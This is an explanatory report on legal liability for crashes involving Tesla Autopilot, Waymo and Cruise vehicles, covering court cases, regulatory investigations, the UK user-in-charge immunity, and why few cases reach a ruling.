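Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. According to 快科技's Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. No ruling on the appeal is known as of early December 2026.

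### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla had won an earlier jury trial over a fatal crash. Fortune (2023) reported that the company blamed the driver, Lee, who it said had been drinking, and argued that nothing proved he had switched Autopilot on. Blaming the driver was less effective in *Benavides*, where the people injured were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

In *People v. Riad*, California prosecutors charged the driver of a Tesla rather than the company. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in December 2019 when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. The relevant earlier conduct was his failure to supervise the car, and he is not known to have argued that he faced a sudden emergency.

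*Mendoza v. Tesla* concerned what Tesla had told drivers about Autopilot. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was using Autopilot on a California freeway when his Model S hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, killing him and seriously injuring his brother. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, the lawsuit alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, leading Mendoza to believe he no longer needed to drive. Tesla replied that Mendoza had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car.

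IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to continue. The parties settled confidentially in September 2026, before a jury could decide whether the advertising had contributed to the crash. Neither report of the settlement mentions an emergency defence.

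### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem in criminal law by creating the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control the car while an authorised system drives it. If the car speeds or hits someone, the user-in-charge generally does not commit a driving offence. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts.

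The immunity continues after a transition demand until the time allowed for taking over runs out. If the person has not taken control by then, the law treats them as the driver. An authorised system must therefore allow enough time for a person to take over, keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with someone who does not respond.

The woman reading her email would have immunity if the car hit the lorry before her two seconds to take over ran out. A regulator should not have authorised a system that gave her so little time. Her legal position is weaker if she grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the motorcyclist, because she is then controlling the car. A court would have to ask what a careful driver could have done in the remaining second. It should give a lot of weight to how the system handed her the emergency, because a person should not be worse off for trying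 to help.

The immunity will not cover people who supervise driver assistance. Someone in McGee's position would remain the driver throughout, and an unauthorised test car like Uber's would not qualify either. The immunity applies only to criminal liability, so a victim's compensation depends on the separate insurance scheme. It will have no practical effect until the wider regulatory framework is in place.

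Other countries give the person in the seat less protection. Singh and Singh explain that German law expects a driver who uses an automated function to stay alert and ready to take back control. They also warn that India's traffic law, written for human drivers, is likely to presume the driver responsible even when a faulty software update caused the crash.

### Whether humans take too much of the blame

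The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, this one protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

Experiments suggest that people assign blame in this way. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked participants who was to blame when a car killed a pedestrian. If a human and a machine shared the driving and both failed to prevent the death, participants blamed the machine less than the human. In one study, the average blame rating for a fully autonomous car and its maker was 75.6. It fell to 59.5 when a human supervisor had also failed to act, although the car had made the same mistake. If only one driver had made a mistake,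 participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine.

Awad and colleagues infer that juries may be too lenient towards the makers of cars that share control with a human, and that national safety rules may be needed. But they did not find such leniency when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Their evidence therefore applies mainly to crashes that somebody could have avoided, as in Tempe and Key Largo, and much less to situations where every option causes harm.

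The strongest reply is that the supervisor accepted a duty to watch. Uber employed Vasquez to do that, and McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on. Each could probably have prevented a death by looking at the road. If the law excused them, supervisors would have less reason to pay attention, and the people around them would be in more danger.

This reply justifies blaming the supervisor, but it doesn't excuse the company. Nobody can concentrate perfectly for hours on a machine that rarely needs help. A company that relies on a person to do so should expect lapses and design for them. The supervisor's blame should therefore depend on whether she lapsed briefly, as almost anyone might, or decided to stream a television show, and on whether an attentive person would have had time to act. The woman who got two seconds' notice should bear no blame, whereas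 Vasquez deserved some.

The outcome in Tempe is still hard to defend as a whole, because the only criminal conviction was of the person with the least control over the design. Uber's in-car camera recorded Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before the crash. If someone had been monitoring the camera, or if software had sounded an alarm, she might have been watching the road when Herzberg crossed. Uber began monitoring its safety drivers in real time only after Herzberg's death.

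## What courts and regulators have done after driverless crashes

A driverless car has no supervisor to prosecute, so after a crash the authorities and the injured person have to deal with the company. Regulators have investigated several such crashes, and federal prosecutors have charged one company. But as of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided who is liable when a driverless car hits someone. The most detailed evidence comes from two crashes in California, in which a pedestrian entered the car's path with very little warning.

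### A child near a school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl on 24th Street in Santa Monica. These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school camera.

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

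The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, so the car must have left that zone less than two seconds before the collision. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside the zone. The car could have obeyed the lower limit and then sped up to 17 mph, so these facts do not show that it was speeding.

Investigators have not confirmed two figures in Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). According to Waymo, the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both the car and the human braked at 7 m/s², the car would have begun braking about 0.3 seconds earlier.

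The human driver in this comparison is modeled by Waymo's NIEON and also approaches at 17 mph, so, as Koopman objects, the comparison cannot show whether 17 mph was a careful speed. Waymo's figures allow a rough check. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, and the square root of 17² − 6² is about 15.9, so a car that slowed from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely in the same distance from 15.9 mph.

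If the car had still been driving at 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. She had come from the car's left and was almost past it when it hit her, so if the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her even without stopping.

This does not prove that Waymo was at fault. The car was 8 mph below the limit, and many people would have driven faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor who studies autonomous vehicles, said that Waymo's cars obey speed limits in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. But the car had been outside the school moments before, while parents were dropping off children, and slowing by 2 mph would have barely delayed the trip.

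NHTSA, the road safety regulator, is investigating this earlier period. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how Waymo's cars behave around schools, including whether they obey speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

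NHTSA referred to a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. The difference could matter because a double-parked car outside a school is a clear sign that a child may be getting out. A queue is a weaker sign, though a careful driver might still expect parents to let children out in one.

Neither agency is known to have published final findings. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and NHTSA has not announced whether it found a defect. KQED reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo.

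### What an investigation can settle

Neither agency would decide in its final report whether Waymo owes the girl compensation. The NTSB identifies causes and recommends improvements. Federal law bars parties from using the NTSB's final report as evidence in a damages claim, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. NHTSA decides whether vehicles have a safety defect that requires a recall.

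NHTSA also judges a whole fleet's behaviour rather than one person's injury. In 2025 it closed a 14-month investigation of 22 incidents involving Waymo cars, 17 of them collisions. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) summarises the outcome as "no systemic safety violations". Someone could still prove that one of the cars had driven carelessly.

The regulator can also act when nobody has been hurt. Austin school district officials said they had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. Riggs told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If the agency finds a defect, a child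 hit near a school bus could use that finding to argue that the company knew of the danger.

### The first impact in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the lane of a Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. Police found the driver "most at fault" but also cited the woman for a traffic violation.

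Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. It published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) relied on the same reports for an academic analysis. Much of what the public knows about the crash therefore depends on evidence that Cruise supplied.

| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
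|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| 1.17 | She separated from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software began to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her | 18.6 mph |

Exponent calculated that the software had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid her. She landed at that moment, so by then the software would have had to react instantly. The calculation did not cover steering. A bike lane lay to the right, behind flexible posts, and swerving into it might have endangered cyclists.

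An earlier response could still have made the impact less severe. Exponent did not estimate by how much, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests that if the software had started braking half a second before the impact, the robotaxi would have hit her at about 13 mph instead of 18.6.

Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her altogether depends on whether it should have responded when the Nissan hit her. It had correctly detected both of them, and their predicted paths pointed to a possible collision. But it did not account for that possibility when planning its own path, and it sped up slightly afterwards. Exponent listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

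Exponent concluded that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her and needed less than 7 metres to stop, so it could have waited two seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second to stop. On those assumptions, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision in two seconds would have stopped about 3 metres short of her, but one who took three seconds would have hit her before braking. Some drivers might also have missed the collision because of glare, or not realised that it could affect their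 lane.

The first impact was therefore unavoidable in practice once she landed in the lane, but a system that braked in response to a collision in the next lane could probably have avoided it. It is reasonable to expect that much foresight from software that can watch every lane at once, but a court might not have required it, and Cruise would have had a plausible defence.

### The second movement

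The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath it. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her along.

Exponent traced this movement to several errors. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate collisions detected only her raised leg. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which triggered a less urgent response than a frontal one would have. The car tried to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, it did not recognise this as an acceptable place to stop.

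The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The car finally stopped because its software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had happened and would have investigated before driving on.

The second movement was clearly avoidable. By then the robotaxi had a safe option, because staying where it was would have prevented the dragging. A sudden emergency defence for that movement would therefore be very weak, whatever a court decided about the first impact.

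Staying still is a good default after hitting someone, but it can also cause harm. According to an incident report described by KQED, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot in November 2025 and stayed there until emergency services lifted the car. Waymo said the passenger had tried to get out while the car was moving. In such a case, either moving forward or waiting could worsen the injury. The company's best precaution is probably to have a person look at the scene before the car moves. In Santa Monica, a remote Waymo employee called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

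### Why the criminal case concerned a report

Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record intended to impede or influence its investigation. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for the offence and agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

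On the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but that part failed to play. That afternoon, Cruise filed a report that was required to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. NHTSA received the full video that day, but Cruise's next report, ten days after the crash, still omitted the dragging. Smith (2024) notes that Cruise's 30-day report did mention it.

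Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone intended to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for an offence that requires intent to impede or influence an investigation. The admission should carry more weight than the law firm's conclusion, since Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

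Its report also suggests how the omission happened. Early news stories wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the initial collision, and Cruise's leaders concentrated on correcting them, with good evidence that the Nissan's driver had caused the emergency. In doing so, they neglected the second movement, for which Cruise had almost no defence.

Prosecutors did not publicly explain why they brought no charge over the driving. One reason is probably that careless driving is mainly a matter for state law, while giving a false record to a federal agency is a federal crime. Another likely reason is that a charge over the driving would have required proof that someone at Cruise had a guilty state of mind months earlier, when engineers were designing the collision response. Knowledge was much easier to prove for the false report, because employees wrote it hours after colleagues had learned what happened.

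Other authorities also penalised Cruise, mostly for what it had told them.

| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits in October 2023 | Safety concerns, and an allegation that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 in 2024 | Incomplete information |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million in 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
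| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 in 2024 | The false record |

Cruise disputed part of the motor vehicle department's account. Its employees said they had played the full video for the department, but Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version they showed. The main official response to the driving itself was the recall that changed how the software behaved after a collision.

The consequences for the business were larger than the fines. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its staff, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

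Cruise also settled with the injured woman. The terms are confidential, but the press reported in 2024 that the amount was $8 million or more. The settlement probably cost Cruise far more than the three fines, which total about $2.1 million.

The settlement does not show how a court would have divided liability between Cruise and the Nissan's driver. In California, a defendant who is partly at fault for an injury may have to pay the victim's entire economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Cruise therefore had a strong reason to settle even though the police mainly blamed the Nissan's driver, particularly if that driver could not pay.

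### *Hanki v. Waymo*

A stranger created the emergency in the Cruise crash, but Jenifer Hanki's lawsuit raises the possibility that one car in a fleet can create an emergency for another. According to Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), the firm representing her, Hanki alleges that she was cycling in a marked bike lane on 7th Street in San Francisco on 16 February 2025 when a passenger in a stopped Waymo car opened its rear door into her path. She says she hit the door and fell into the next lane, where a second Waymo car struck her as it moved towards the kerb to drop someone off.

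She sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in June 2025. She alleges negligence and claims that the "Safe Exit" system, which should warn passengers about cyclists, did not work as intended. She also accuses Waymo of misleading regulators about the danger of its drop-offs. No judgment in the case is known.

If the second car had no time to avoid Hanki, Waymo could argue that it faced a sudden emergency. But a defendant who caused the emergency cannot use this defence. Because Waymo ran both cars, Hanki's lawyers could argue that it created the danger by stopping the first car in an unsafe place or failing to warn its passenger.

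Waymo could reply that the passenger caused the danger by opening the door without looking. The passenger was a customer rather than an employee, so the company would not automatically be liable for that mistake. Hanki would need to show that Waymo's own conduct made the mistake more likely. Passengers often open doors carelessly, so a company that drops off thousands of people every day should expect it. Her case would be strong if the first car stopped beside the bike lane when a safer place was available, and weaker if it chose the best place and warned the passenger clearly.

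She also alleges battery and intentional infliction of emotional distress, which look much harder to prove. Battery generally requires intent to make a harmful or offensive contact, and even a company that knew its drop-offs were risky did not necessarily intend a car to hit her. Her negligence claim is also more useful to other victims, because a ruling on it could clarify whether a company can treat an emergency as unexpected for one of its cars when another of its cars created it.

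### Why there are so few rulings

Most disputes end before a judge rules. General Motors settled with Oscar Nilsson, and Cruise settled with the woman one of its cars dragged. Driver-assistance cases also settle. Tesla settled the *Mendoza* case shortly before a jury could consider it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026).

A company with a large fleet has a reason to settle that an ordinary driver lacks, because a ruling in one case can affect many others. Suppose a claim is worth $1 million and the company has an 80 per cent chance of losing at trial, so it expects to pay $800,000. If a loss would also add $2 million to the cost of its other claims, and a win would save it $2 million, going to trial adds an expected $1.2 million to the cost of those claims. The company would therefore gain by settling for anything up to $2 million, twice what the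 claim is worth.

If the company had only a 20 per cent chance of losing, the same calculation would favour a trial. Early rulings may therefore come mainly from cases in which the company has an unusually good defence, which could make the law look more favourable to companies than it would be in a typical case. Even a trial may not create a precedent, because a jury verdict does not bind other courts. They generally have to follow only the published decisions of higher courts.

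Arbitration keeps other disputes out of court. Cowan (2026) explains in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* that people who open a Waymo account agree to take injury claims to a private arbitrator. He thinks this agreement is enforceable. Someone injured in a conventional ride-hailing car may be able to sue its driver in court while arbitrating against the company, but a driverless car has no driver to sue.

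It is less clear whether Waymo's terms bind a guest on someone else's ride. Waymo claims they do, but a guest without an account has not clicked to accept them. Cowan expects the answer to depend on facts such as whether the guest knew about the terms, often rode as a guest or was a child. Tesla's vehicle purchase agreement also requires arbitration, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*.

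Arbitration explains little about cases like Hanki's or the two pedestrian crashes. Cowan writes that pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles can go to court if they have no Waymo account. That condition could become important as more people use the service. A pedestrian who once ordered a robotaxi might have to argue that the arbitration agreement does not apply when a robotaxi hits her on a walk months later. She would have a good argument, since she was not using the service at the time, but the dispute could delay her case.

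Many crashes also cause too little harm to justify a lawsuit. None of the 22 incidents in NHTSA's closed investigation led to a reported injury, and the girl in Santa Monica did not need an ambulance. If a car brakes well in an emergency, the victim is hurt less and could win less compensation, so crashes in which the car reduced the harm are especially unlikely to reach a judge.

Cowan's guide, written for claimants' lawyers in July 2026, cites no decided case about a driverless crash. He advises them to plead negligence as well as a product defect, and to demand immediately that the company preserve its sensor data, video and remote assistance logs. He expects companies to object that the evidence contains trade secrets, and thinks courts will need to issue protective orders. These orders can give the injured person's lawyers the evidence they need while keeping it from the public, so later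 claimants may learn little even from a well-fought case.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig expects AB 1777, a California law that took effect in July 2026, to lead to citations against companies when their driverless cars break traffic rules. A citation would not prove that a violation caused an injury, but it could give a court an official record of how a car was driving before an emergency, without the injured person first having to persuade the company to release its logs.
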